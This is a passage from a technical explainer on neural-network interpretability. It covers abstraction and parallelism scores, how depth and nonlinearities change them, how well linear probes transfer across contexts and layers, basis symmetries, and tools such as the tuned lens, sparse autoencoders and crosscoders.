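Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into two measurements in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. Both start from a list of conditions, each of which is one combination of the variables, such as "square on the left".

Cross-context generalization here is the linear decoder's performance on conditions left out of training, averaged over the different ways of choosing those conditions. Ordinary cross-validation tests a decoder on new examples of conditions it saw in training, so the decoder can do well even if the conditions have nothing in common.

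The parallelism score is the cosine between the directions. The conditions on one side of a distinction (squares) can be paired with those on the other (circles) in several ways, and Bernardi and colleagues report the pairing with the highest score.

Suppose a layer's average responses to the four toy pictures are random points in a high-dimensional space. A linear decoder can separate any two of the pictures from the other two, so shape, position and their product are all readable. But a shape decoder trained only on objects on the right performs at chance on objects on the left, because the shape directions on the two sides are unrelated. In Code A, the four points form a square, so decoders for shape and position both generalize, but no linear decoder can read the product. Lifting the corners of the square out of their plane gives something like Code C with a weak interaction, where both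 decoders still generalize and the product becomes readable.

Bernardi and colleagues use the *shattering dimensionality* to measure how much a linear decoder can read in total. It is the decoder's average accuracy over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. Representations with high values usually generalize poorly, but the distorted square has a high value and generalizes well. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) applies the parallelism score to the rules of a task, and proposes that a high score helps people combine familiar rules in new ways.

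### Monkeys and a digit network

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to look at one of four images and then either release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, the correct response earned a drink. Every 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning, and each image required the opposite response. After seeing one image under the new rules, the monkeys responded to the others better than chance, which shows that they had inferred which set of rules applied. Four images under two sets of rules make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways.

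The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Just before an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could read most of the 35 splits from every area, but very few generalized. The context (the current set of rules) and the value of the previous trial (whether it was a rewarded type) generalized in all three areas. The previous action generalized in both prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, even though a decoder could read it there.

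The difference between readability and generalization was even clearer after the image appeared. For most of the next second, a decoder trained on all conditions could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-context generalization was at chance. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the decision itself may cause this. The correct response depends on the combination of image and context, and mixing the two nonlinearly adds dimensions to the code. They had too little data from the brief moment of the decision to test this explanation.

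They also report that generalization for context was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same three areas. These drops were not statistically significant, but their uncertainty was about three times that of the drops in generalization, and in the two prefrontal areas they were nearly as large. The data therefore link generalization to behaviour but do not establish that ordinary decodability is unrelated to it.

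Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was even and whether it was greater than 4. In the second hidden layer, a linear decoder was close to perfect on all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four. However, only parity and magnitude, the two distinctions the network had to report, generalized better than chance, so only those two had a consistent direction.

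Bernardi and colleagues also trained a network by reinforcement learning on a simulated version of the monkeys' task. In a considerable fraction of runs, its last layer represented the context in an abstract format, even though the context was not explicit in either the input or the output.

### Two variables and their interaction

Yang, Saxe and Latham give a theory of when training produces such consistent directions, using the smallest case in which the question arises. Their pictures have a shape $s$, as in the toy world, and a colour $p$ ($+1$ for red, $-1$ for blue), which takes the place of position as the context. A layer has four average responses, one for each kind of picture, and there is exactly one way to write them as

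$$\mu(s,p) = \mu_0 + s\,\mu_S + p\,\mu_P + sp\,\mu_{SP}.$$

Subtracting the circle from the square in context $p$ gives the shape direction $2(\mu_S + p\,\mu_{SP})$. The signal $\mu_S$ is the part of this direction that both contexts share, and the interaction $\mu_{SP}$ is the part that changes sign with the context. If the two are perpendicular, the abstraction score, which is the cosine between the two shape directions, is

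$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert \mu_S\rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_{SP}\rVert^2}{\lVert \mu_S\rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_{SP}\rVert^2} = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert \mu_{SP}\rVert^2}{\lVert \mu_S\rVert^2}.$$

In Code C, $\nu$ is the square of the interaction strength. If $\mu_S$ and $\mu_{SP}$ aren't perpendicular, the numerator stays the same and the denominator shrinks. The formula then gives a cosine with the right sign but too close to zero.

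Only the interaction lowers the score; the term $\mu_P$ drops out. A layer can therefore keep all of the context, and even encode it more strongly than the shape, and still score perfectly for shape.

Yang and colleagues treat their score as equivalent to the parallelism score, but they always compare a square with a circle in the same context, while Bernardi and colleagues take the highest score across several pairings. The two scores can differ when directions reverse. For Code C with an interaction strength of 2, pairing within each position gives −0.6, and pairing each square with the circle at the other position gives 0. The parallelism score is the higher value, 0, which does not show the reversal.

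### From the score to a probe's error

The score matters in practice because it affects how well a probe transfers. Take a probe that reads along the red shape direction and apply it to blue pictures, after subtracting the midpoint between the average blue square and the average blue circle. Let $u$ be the blue shape direction, so that the two blue averages now sit at $+u/2$ and $-u/2$. Along the probe's direction they sit at $\pm\lVert u\rVert\alpha/2$, because $\alpha$ is the cosine between the two directions. If individual pictures scatter around these averages in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ along the probe, the fraction the probe gets wrong is

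$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Suppose $\lVert u\rVert/2\sigma = 3$, so that a probe along the blue direction itself would misclassify about 0.1% of the pictures. The transferred probe misclassifies 7% with $\alpha = 0.5$, 27% with $\alpha = 0.2$, and 50% with $\alpha = 0$, which is chance. With $\alpha = -0.5$ it misclassifies 93%, because it labels most squares as circles. If $\alpha$ is low but positive, a larger ratio can compensate. With a ratio of 10 instead of 3, a probe transferred at $\alpha = 0.2$ misclassifies only 2%.

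This derivation assumes nothing about the network that produced the activations, but it does assume that the researcher can find the midpoint of the new context. If the averages shift between contexts and the researcher doesn't correct for this, a probe can fail even at a score of 1. Yang and colleagues compared the formula with the errors of transferred probes on a small ReLU network during training, and found a close match.

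### How training sets the final score

To study the effect of training, Yang and colleagues solve for how a linear network with one hidden layer learns. The network has no nonlinear function between its layers, so it can only compute weighted sums of its input, but its learning is still complicated because the two sets of weights multiply each other. They assume that the signal, context and interaction parts are mutually perpendicular in the inputs and in the targets (the outputs the network should produce), and that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer.

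Under these assumptions each part grows on its own. Let $\lambda_m$ be the strength (proportional to squared length) of part $m$ in the hidden layer, and let $x_m$ and $y_m$ be its strengths in the inputs and the targets. Then

$$\frac{d\lambda_m}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\, x_m y_m\, \lambda_m}{(1+\gamma\lambda_m)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is large if training penalizes large output weights only weakly.

Late in training $\lambda_m$ is large, and the right-hand side is close to $2x_m y_m/(\gamma\lambda_m)$. The square of $\lambda_m$ then grows at the constant rate $4x_m y_m/\gamma$, so $\lambda_m$ itself becomes proportional to $\sqrt{x_m y_m}$. Dividing the interaction's strength by the signal's gives $\nu = \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}$, where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the ratios in the inputs and the targets. The final score is therefore

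$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

In one of their simulations, $\nu_x = 0.39$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$. The inputs score 0.44 and the targets 0.85, and the hidden layer ends at 0.70. If either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction, the final score is 1. Separate yes-or-no labels for each variable contain no interaction, which fits what Bernardi and colleagues found for parity and magnitude, though their network wasn't linear. A language model trained to predict the next word has targets sampled from a distribution that nobody designed, so they may well contain interactions.

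The score can also rise above its final value and come back down. Early in training, $\lambda_m$ is small and grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $x_m y_m$. If the signal has the larger rate, it becomes much larger than the interaction. Its growth then slows while the interaction is still growing exponentially, so the interaction partly catches up and the score falls. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the score gets to 1 and the longer it stays there. In this theory, two identical networks trained on the same data can differ in how well probes transfer only because one stopped training earlier.

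The assumption that the output weights are optimal affects this early phase. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, the score under this assumption peaked early and came close to the score under ordinary training only later. But a small convolutional network trained in the ordinary way also had a score that didn't rise steadily and settled well below 1, so overshooting isn't only an artefact of the assumption.

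### Equal steps from layer to layer

The theory extends to a linear network with $L$ hidden layers if the network is *balanced*, meaning that every layer amplifies a given part by the same factor, though the factor may differ between parts. A network that starts balanced stays balanced during training.

In each layer, then, the ratio of interaction to signal changes by the same factor $r$. After $\ell$ layers it is

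$$\nu^{(\ell)} = \nu_x\, r^{\ell}.$$

The logarithm of $\nu$ changes by the same amount at every layer. To turn this into a statement about the score, solve $\alpha = (1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$ for $\nu$ and take logarithms:

$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha} = -\tfrac12\log\nu.$$

So the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the score, arctanh, moves in equal steps from the input to the last hidden layer:

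$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha^{(\ell)} = \Big(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\Big)\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_x + \frac{\ell}{L}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha^{(L)},$$

where $\alpha_x$ is the score of the inputs. This holds at every moment of training. For example, let the score be 0.2 at the input and 0.9 at layer 6:

| Layer | $\nu$ | arctanh of the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | 0.667 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
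| 1 | 0.437 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.187 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.123 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 1.26 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.053 | 1.47 | 0.90 |

Halfway through the network the score is 0.68, well above the plain average of 0.55. The first layer raises the score by 0.19 and the last by 0.05, although each reduces the interaction relative to the signal by 34%. A score that levels off in the later layers therefore doesn't show that those layers have stopped reducing the interaction.

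At the end of training the targets fit into the same sequence, one step beyond the last hidden layer:

$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha^{(L)}_\infty = \frac{1}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_x + \frac{L}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_y,$$

where $\alpha_y$ is the score of the targets. If the network in the table has finished training, its targets must have a score of 0.93. With a single hidden layer and the same data, that layer would have ended at 0.74.

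The score rises from layer to layer, and ends higher in the last hidden layer of a deeper network, only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs, $\alpha_y > \alpha_x$. If the targets are less abstract than the inputs, both trends reverse. For example, if a network has to report only whether shape and context match, the target is the product $sp$, whose score for shape is −1. Training then pushes the hidden layers towards a shape direction that reverses when the context changes. Othello-GPT, which encodes pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of by colour, loosely resembles this case.

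In the limiting case of perfectly clean targets, every hidden layer's score approaches 1 if training continues indefinitely, because arctanh of 1 is infinite, and the gradual rise from layer to layer disappears. The proof of equal steps covers only balanced linear networks. A real network need not be balanced, and it has nonlinear functions between its layers.

### Nonlinear functions pull the score towards zero

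Yang and colleagues also prove what happens to the score when a layer applies its nonlinear function to its weighted sums. The proof covers the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant between 0 and 1 (the ordinary ReLU has the constant 0), and erf, an S-shaped function. It also requires infinitely many units in the layer, with weighted sums that behave like independent draws from a bell curve. In that case

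$$\alpha_{\text{after}} = A\,\alpha_{\text{before}}, \qquad 0 \le A \le 1.$$

They call this the attenuation law. Neither function can raise a positive score, and both usually lower it. A negative score also moves towards zero.

The reason is easiest to see for the ReLU. Let each unit in a very wide layer compute $z = w_1 s + w_2 p$ with random weights. There is no interaction in these sums, and their score is 1. The ReLU can be written as

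$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \frac{z}{2} + \frac{|z|}{2}.$$

The term $z/2$ keeps the signal. The term $|z|/2$ doesn't change when shape and context both flip, so it can contain only a constant and the product $sp$, which is an interaction. For weights of equal typical size, the general formula gives a score of $1/(\pi-1)$, or about 0.47, down from a perfect 1 before the ReLU.

Applying erf to the same sums leaves the score at 1, because erf is odd ($\mathrm{erf}(-z) = -\mathrm{erf}(z)$) and so can't create a term that stays the same when both variables flip. Adding a constant input to the units breaks this symmetry, and erf then lowers the score too.

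A network can still become more abstract with depth, because the law describes only how one operation changes the score within a layer, and the next set of weights can raise the score again. For example, subtracting a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ from one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ gives back $z$, and the score returns to 1. From one layer to the next, the score can fall at the nonlinear function and rise at the weighted sums, and training determines which effect is larger.

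The choice of activation function also affects the solution that training reaches. In an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, an erf network behaves much as the linear theory predicts if its units stay in the nearly straight part of the curve and the penalty on the output weights is weak enough. With a ReLU, the final score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Targets free of interaction guarantee a score of 1 in a linear network, but with a ReLU they do so only if $\nu_x \le 1$, which means the inputs have a score of at least zero. As the interaction in the inputs grows without limit, the final score with a ReLU falls to −1. These results are for the weighted sums before the ReLU, and they assume that shape and context are equally strong and that the targets average zero.

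### Depth in trained networks and in visual cortex

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on networks that break its assumptions by training small residual networks on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects in a room. They used red and blue cubes and spheres, and let the object's size and orientation and the colours of the floor and walls vary. They defined the targets themselves, including an interaction of known strength that gave the targets a score of 0.6 in the depth experiments.

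Yang and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6 and 8 blocks from 20 random starts each. The score in the last layer rose with the number of blocks, and within the 8-block networks it rose from block to block. In a separate experiment, larger initial weights lowered the highest score reached during training, as the theory predicts. They call the agreement qualitative. Many rules would produce a rising curve, so the rise is weak evidence for equal steps in arctanh.

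The score for shape also rises with depth when DINOv3, a large vision transformer from Meta, processes the same pictures. DINOv3 learned from photographs without labels, so it never had targets for shape and colour. That makes the result more interesting as an observation, but it also makes it hard to check the condition that targets must be more abstract than inputs.

The last test of depth used published recordings from macaque monkeys. Area V4 lies partway along the ventral stream, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) lies near its end. Yang and colleagues chose four categories of object that combine two variables: boats (artificial, no limbs), tables (artificial, limbs), fruits (natural, no limbs) and animals (natural, limbs). To compare the areas fairly, they used 88 recording sites from each. The scores were higher in IT by 0.676 for having limbs and by 0.682 for being natural. Probes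 trained in one context and tested in the other gave these accuracies:

| Variable | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Limbs | 37.1% | 59.9% |
| Natural | 38.9% | 65.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so probes transferred only modestly well in IT and systematically gave the wrong answer in V4. In the formula for a probe's error, accuracy below 50% corresponds to a negative score, meaning that the interaction outweighs the signal. Here the interaction is the contrast between animals and boats on one side and tables and fruits on the other. If V4 responds strongly to that contrast, for whatever visual reason, the response lowers the scores for both limbs and naturalness. The two rows are therefore not independent confirmations, and with only four categories, the result could depend heavily on the choice of categories.

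### Removing one nonlinear function

If nonlinear functions weaken the score, removing one should improve it. Yang and colleagues tested this on transformers, whose blocks each contain a small feed-forward network with a GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They replaced the GELU with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, in one block at a time and measured the score in the residual stream right after that block. In DINOv3, the score for shape rose or stayed the same at each of the 24 blocks.

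The attenuation law motivates this experiment but doesn't strictly predict its result. The proof doesn't cover the GELU, and real layers have a finite number of units. The residual stream also contains the outputs of all earlier blocks, so replacing one GELU changes only the latest addition to it.

For language, they used Gemma 4 E2B, a small open Google model with 35 blocks, and 18 language pairs such as English and Spanish. Each language pair had 80 pairs of common words, such as "dog" and "perro". For each word pair, they subtracted one word's vector in the final residual stream from the other's. The score was the average cosine between two of these differences, taken over all 3,160 combinations, so a score of 1 would mean that the step from English to Spanish has the same direction for every word.

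The average score over the 18 language pairs was 0.207. Replacing the GELU in the last block raised the average to 0.242 and increased the score for every pair. In gated blocks, where one signal multiplies another, they removed only the nonlinear part of the gate, so the block didn't become fully linear. They also trained a probe to tell the two languages apart on 40 of the word pairs and tested it on the other 40. Its average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, though it fell for one pair, French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

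These differences in accuracy are small. Each test had 80 words, so the drop for French and Spanish is one word, and the average gain is less than one word per language pair. Fifteen of the 18 pairs include English, and all 18 used the same split into training and test items, so they don't count as 18 separate experiments. The rise in the score is more consistent. Replacing the GELU with another function that distorts the block equally would help show whether linearity is what matters.

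The probe reaches 94% even though the average cosine is only about 0.2, because it was trained on 40 words and the individual differences between words largely cancel. Suppose each word's step from English to Spanish is the sum of a shared part and a part peculiar to that word, with all of these parts perpendicular to one another. A cosine of 0.207 between two words' steps then means that the shared part makes up about a fifth of the squared length. The step for one word has a cosine of 0.45 with the shared direction, while the average step over 40 words has a cosine of 0.96 with it. A single linear readout trained on enough contexts can therefore work in nearly every context, even though the directions in any two contexts have little in common.

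In this test the language is the content and the word is the context. Testing whether Gemma represents meaning independently of language would mean swapping the two and comparing the step from "dog" to "cat" with the step from "perro" to "gato". If the step from "dog" to "perro" exactly equals the step from "cat" to "gato", the two steps between animals are also equal, because the four words form a parallelogram. If the match is only partial, the score for meaning can be much higher or lower than the score for language, because the same interaction is compared with a different signal.

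## Do the directions that carry the invariant content change from layer to layer?

A probe that works in every context at one layer can still fail a few layers later if the network encodes the same content along a different direction there. In the language models that researchers measured in 2026, the directions for concepts such as sentiment or credibility turn with depth. However, a layer can turn a direction a long way without disturbing what a probe trained on an earlier layer reads, so the angles alone may overstate how much this matters.

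### Which bases could a network prefer?

When only linear steps write and read a vector of activations, the next weights can undo any invertible change of coordinates. The output stays the same, so a training loss that depends only on the output can't favour one set of coordinates over another.

A nonlinear function between the layers removes most of this freedom. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, define the *intertwiner group* of an activation function $\sigma$ as the set of invertible matrices $A$ for which some invertible $B$ satisfies

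$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The next layer's weights can undo $B$, so a change of coordinates from this group leaves the function of the network intact.

For the ReLU, the group contains only permutations of the units combined with positive rescalings. Doubling a unit's input doubles its output, and the next layer can compensate by halving the matching weight. A 45-degree rotation is not in the group. The inputs $(-1,-3)$ and $(-2,-1)$ both become $(0,0)$ after the ReLU. If we first rotate them as in Code B, the ReLU gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$ for one and $(0,0)$ for the other. A matrix $B$ would have to send $(0,0)$ to both of these points, which is impossible. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, the group contains only permutations.

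Godfrey and colleagues checked this on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze everything up to that layer, and retrained the rest. The networks recovered much better from a random permutation and rescaling than from a random rotation. They also used network dissection to count how many units matched a human concept. Rotating the basis reduced the count in a ResNet-50 with a ReLU at the end of its last residual block, but not in a ResNet-50 without that ReLU or in a newer network that has none there. So the units are a natural basis where a function acts on each of them separately, but not obviously elsewhere.

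Even with a ReLU, two networks can use their units differently. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. When the join could only permute and rescale units, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers. It fell noticeably less with an unrestricted linear map, so the units of one network are not simply the other's units reordered and rescaled.

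No such function acts one by one on the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream. Each block reads the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another. The coordinates can be changed freely, but unlike in a plain stack of layers, the change must be the same at every layer that residual connections join, because the skip connection adds the old vector to the new output. Godfrey and colleagues therefore require the same matrix $A$ at all of these layers. One arbitrary choice sets the coordinates at every depth, so if a concept's direction differs between layers 10 and 20, the difference comes from what the blocks in between added to the stream.

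Individual units of the residual stream are more likely to carry information than random directions, contrary to what this reasoning predicts. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, and confidently rules out two other explanations, layer normalization and rounding errors. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. If we rotate the stream, each weight becomes a mixture of the old ones, and the division gives a different result. Training then depends on the coordinates even though the function doesn't. Plain gradient descent has no such division, and in a later experiment a 12-million-parameter model trained with it developed no special units.

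The choice of directions otherwise seems largely accidental. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer language models with 125 million parameters and inserted a fixed rotation partway through the residual stream. Twenty-five runs with thirteen different rotations reached the same quality. He also compared two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, after aligning the directions that their outputs read. The two models held their concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, as expected of unrelated frames. An odd-looking direction for a concept may therefore be one of many equally good choices.

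### Measurements that don't depend on the coordinates

If the coordinates are partly arbitrary, a good measurement shouldn't depend on them. A refitted linear probe comes close to this. Let the new coordinates be $h' = Ah + c$, an affine change, which combines an invertible matrix with a shift. For any probe $w \cdot h + b$, the choice

$$w' = (A^{-1})^{\top} w, \qquad b' = b - w' \cdot c$$

gives the same score for every input, since $w' \cdot h' + b' = w \cdot h + b$. Whether a linear probe can read a variable is therefore a fact about the layer and not about its coordinates. The same holds for probes that use all products of two activations, which are the next family up. It doesn't hold for a probe restricted to single units or to a handful of them. In practice there is a small exception for linear probes too, because the usual fitting methods penalise large weights, and how large the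 weights must be depends on the coordinates.

So an "unnatural basis" that differs from a natural one only by an affine change is harmless if the probe is refitted. But the angles between directions do depend on the coordinates. For example, the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis by a factor of ten turns them into $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, which have a cosine of 0.98. A few units with very large activations can have the same effect in a real layer.

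Leask and Al Moubayed achieve stability in another way, by rewriting a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activation vectors, without losing task performance. The resulting probes don't change under affine transformations, because the example activations transform along with the coordinates. In principle, one could take the activations of the same ten inputs at another layer and combine them with the same weights.

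### Training a probe at one layer and testing it at another

The direct test for direction drift is to train a probe at layer $i$, apply it unchanged at layer $j$, and compare it with a new probe trained at layer $j$. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the content is still linearly accessible, but not along the old direction. If both fail, layer $j$ has lost the content or holds it in a form like Code D. Scoring the probes with a measure that ignores shifts and changes of scale, such as a correlation, helps because activations in a residual stream tend to grow with depth, and that growth alone can make an old probe with a fixed threshold fail.

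A success on transfer doesn't mean that the direction has stayed put. Let $w$ and $v$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose that layer $i$ encodes shape as $s\,w$. The next layer adds a second copy along $v$, so the stream holds

$$h = s\,w + s\,v.$$

The encoding direction, the difference between the activations for a square and for a circle, has turned 45 degrees, from $w$ to $(w+v)/\sqrt2$. But the old probe still computes $w \cdot h = s$, as before. The change from Code A to Code B was also a turn of 45 degrees, but there the old probe gave zero for half of the pictures, because the layer had moved the position onto the direction that the old probe reads.

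The same turn can also come with interference. Suppose the layer adds the second copy along $v$ and also writes an unrelated, normally distributed signal $n$, with a standard deviation of 2, along $w$. The average difference between squares and circles is the same as before, so the encoding direction has again turned by 45 degrees. The old probe now computes $s + n$ and is right only 69% of the time, while a new probe along $v$ makes no mistakes.

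Over many layers, the effect on the old probe depends on the directions in which the layers add to the signal. A layer can turn the encoding direction by 29 degrees by adding a component at right angles to the current signal and 0.55 times as long. If every layer does this, the old probe keeps its full reading as long as each addition is at right angles to all the earlier ones, but if all the turns take place in one plane, the later additions start to cancel the original signal.

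| Layers passed | Total turn, fresh directions | Old probe reads | Total turn, one plane | Old probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29° | $s$ | 29° | $s$ |
| 2 | 40° | $s$ | 58° | $0.69s$ |
| 3 | 48° | $s$ | 87° | $0.08s$ |
| 4 | 54° | $s$ | 116° | $-0.75s$ |

Because of such cases, the angle between two encoding directions can't stand in for the transfer test.

The angle between two *probes* is even less informative. If two units both hold $s$, one probe can read the first unit and another the second, so the probes are perpendicular even though their outputs are identical.

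A comparison between real models shows that a direction can turn without making a probe fail. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones. He then applied them unchanged to models that developers had made by training those base models further. These successors start from the base models' weights, so they inherit their coordinates. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the distilled models, which had learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, the direction turned about as much as 38 control directions unrelated to safety. The size of the turn didn't predict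 the change in accuracy.

The evidence that probes fail to transfer is clearer between layers of one model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applies the test to Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model. The researchers let the model choose between pairs of tasks, estimated from the choices how much it favoured each task, and trained linear probes to predict this value at 20 layers. Probes trained separately at each layer worked at every depth. The correlation between predicted and actual values was already about 0.6 at layer 2, peaked at 0.825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly. From about layer 26 onwards, a probe trained at one layer also predicted well at any other layer in that range, but probes transferred poorly between early and late layers in both directions.

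The cosines between the probes followed the same pattern. Probes from layer 29 onwards had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another and at least 0.8 with their neighbours, while early probes were close to perpendicular to late ones. Layer 59 lies at 95% of the depth, which puts layer 29 just before the midpoint, so the direction is fairly steady for a little over half of the network. The paper describes it as a single axis that holds across most of the network, which understates the early change.

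The early failures may also have occurred because an early probe predicts preferences from the topic of a task, while a late probe uses something closer to the preference itself. In that case, the network would have computed new content rather than re-encoded the old. An experiment at layer 32 makes this a serious possibility. The researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted preferences almost as well for the usual mix of tasks, but its accuracy collapsed on topics missing from its training data. The layer therefore holds several directions that predict preferences through the topic, and only one that generalizes. Testing the early probes on unfamiliar topics would help show whether the content changes between layers or only the way it is encoded.

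The same paper gives an example in which the angle between probes is a weak guide to what they read. Probes trained while the model played different personas had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09 at layer 32. Yet a probe trained on one persona predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44, and for every pair the correlation was higher than the similarity between the two personas' preferences alone would produce.

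### Maps between layers and the tuned lens

When a probe trained on one layer fails on a later one, a researcher can try to map one layer to the other. The simplest map is a regression that predicts the activations at layer $j$ from those at layer $i$, as Lenc and Vedaldi did for transformed images. It assumes that one affine map relates the two layers for every input. It can also explain 99.9% of the variation in a layer and still lose a concept entirely, if that concept accounts for only the other 0.1%. Fitting the map to the concept itself makes a good match too easy to find, because with a few concepts and 768 dimensions, some rotation will match nearly anything.

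The *logit lens* passes a middle layer's activations straight through the unembedding, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for each word or piece of a word. This assumes that middle layers already use the directions that the unembedding reads, and before the last few layers it usually returns little of interest. The *tuned lens* of 2023 improves on it by first applying an affine map, trained separately for each layer to bring the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

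Such a translator is trained to preserve only what affects the next word, so it can lose other differences between activations that lead to the same prediction. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, points out that concepts like credibility have no obvious word of their own, so a method that reads out vocabulary isn't suited to tracking them. A translator can also do some of the later layers' computation. If a middle layer contains information that helps predict the answer but not the answer itself, the translator can learn to make that prediction, and the answer will appear to be present in an earlier layer than it is.

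A successful translation also doesn't show that the network rotates its content into place. Oskin examined layers 8 to 11 of his models, where the prediction forms. The rotation that best maps the activations at the start of this span to those at the end captured only 38% of the change, and 64% of the final state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply. The activations also grew in length by a factor of 1.74, whereas a rotation preserves length. When he built a fixed rotation into a network, the same method recovered it perfectly. The ordinary models mostly add the answer to the stream, and we can't tell this apart from rotation by training a translator on the activations.

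Oskin also offers a reason why middle layers would avoid the directions that the output reads. Attention averages information from different positions in the text. If that information lay along the output directions, the averaging would blur together the predictions of neighbouring positions. When he rotated what attention passes between positions by 10 degrees towards the output directions, the prediction loss increased 64 times as much as after a random rotation of the same size. Without the averaging, the ratio was 1.05. This is good evidence that the arrangement helps a model that was trained with it. But the arrangement isn't necessary, because models that Oskin forced to keep every layer close to the output directions could reach nearly the same benchmark scores. In those models, attention and the feed-forward layers produced huge contributions that nearly cancelled.

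### Matching features between layers

The next group of tools tracks many features at once, without a label for any of them. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a long list of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, called a dictionary, such that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k, \qquad f_k \ge 0, \text{ with most } f_k = 0.$$

The number $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ for that input. A researcher can train one dictionary per layer and look for pairs of features that correspond.

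Matching features by the cosine between their directions works only if the directions barely turn between layers. Matching them by how strongly they activate across many inputs works under any rotation, because the layers don't need to share coordinates. But two features that usually occur together can match without having the same content. Separately trained dictionaries may also divide the same content differently. For example, one layer may have a feature for dogs while the next has one for puppies and one for adult dogs, each active half as often. Each of these two then correlates with the dog feature at only about 0.71, even though the network has kept all the content.

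The dictionaries also leave part of the activation unexplained, and matching cannot track that part. How well a dictionary works on changed activations varies by model. Tsatsos describes experiments in which Kissane and colleagues (2024) applied a base model's dictionary to the chat model made from it. For Mistral-7B, the base dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting words, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. For a small Gemma model, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

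A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for several layers together. Each feature has a single strength $f_k$, computed from all the layers, and a separate direction $d_k^{(\ell)}$ for each layer $\ell$:

$$h^{(\ell)} \approx b^{(\ell)} + \sum_k f_k\, d_k^{(\ell)}.$$

The drift of a feature can then be measured as the angle between its directions at successive layers. This assumes that the content has the same strength at every layer, apart from a fixed scale. The assumption suits a feature that the network computes once and then carries along better than one it computes gradually over several layers, such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses. Because the strength depends on late layers too, a crosscoder can also assign an early direction to something the network only works out later, if the early layers hold anything correlated with it. And because training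 rewards using few active features, the crosscoder may merge two features that tend to occur together. The merged feature's direction would then seem to change with depth, when in fact one piece of content had replaced another.

*Cross-layer transcoders* model what the layers write to the stream rather than what the stream holds. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for a feed-forward layer, trained to produce the same output from the same input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate direction for each. If a network writes the same content at layers 5, 6 and 7 along three different directions, one feature can describe all of it. But a transcoder can match the network's outputs without matching its intermediate steps. A feature at layer 3 can contribute directly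 to the output at layer 8, even if the real network computes that contribution in stages. The transcoder also doesn't model what moves through attention. As with crosscoders, only an intervention on the real network can establish that the network uses the feature this way.

### How far do concept directions turn?

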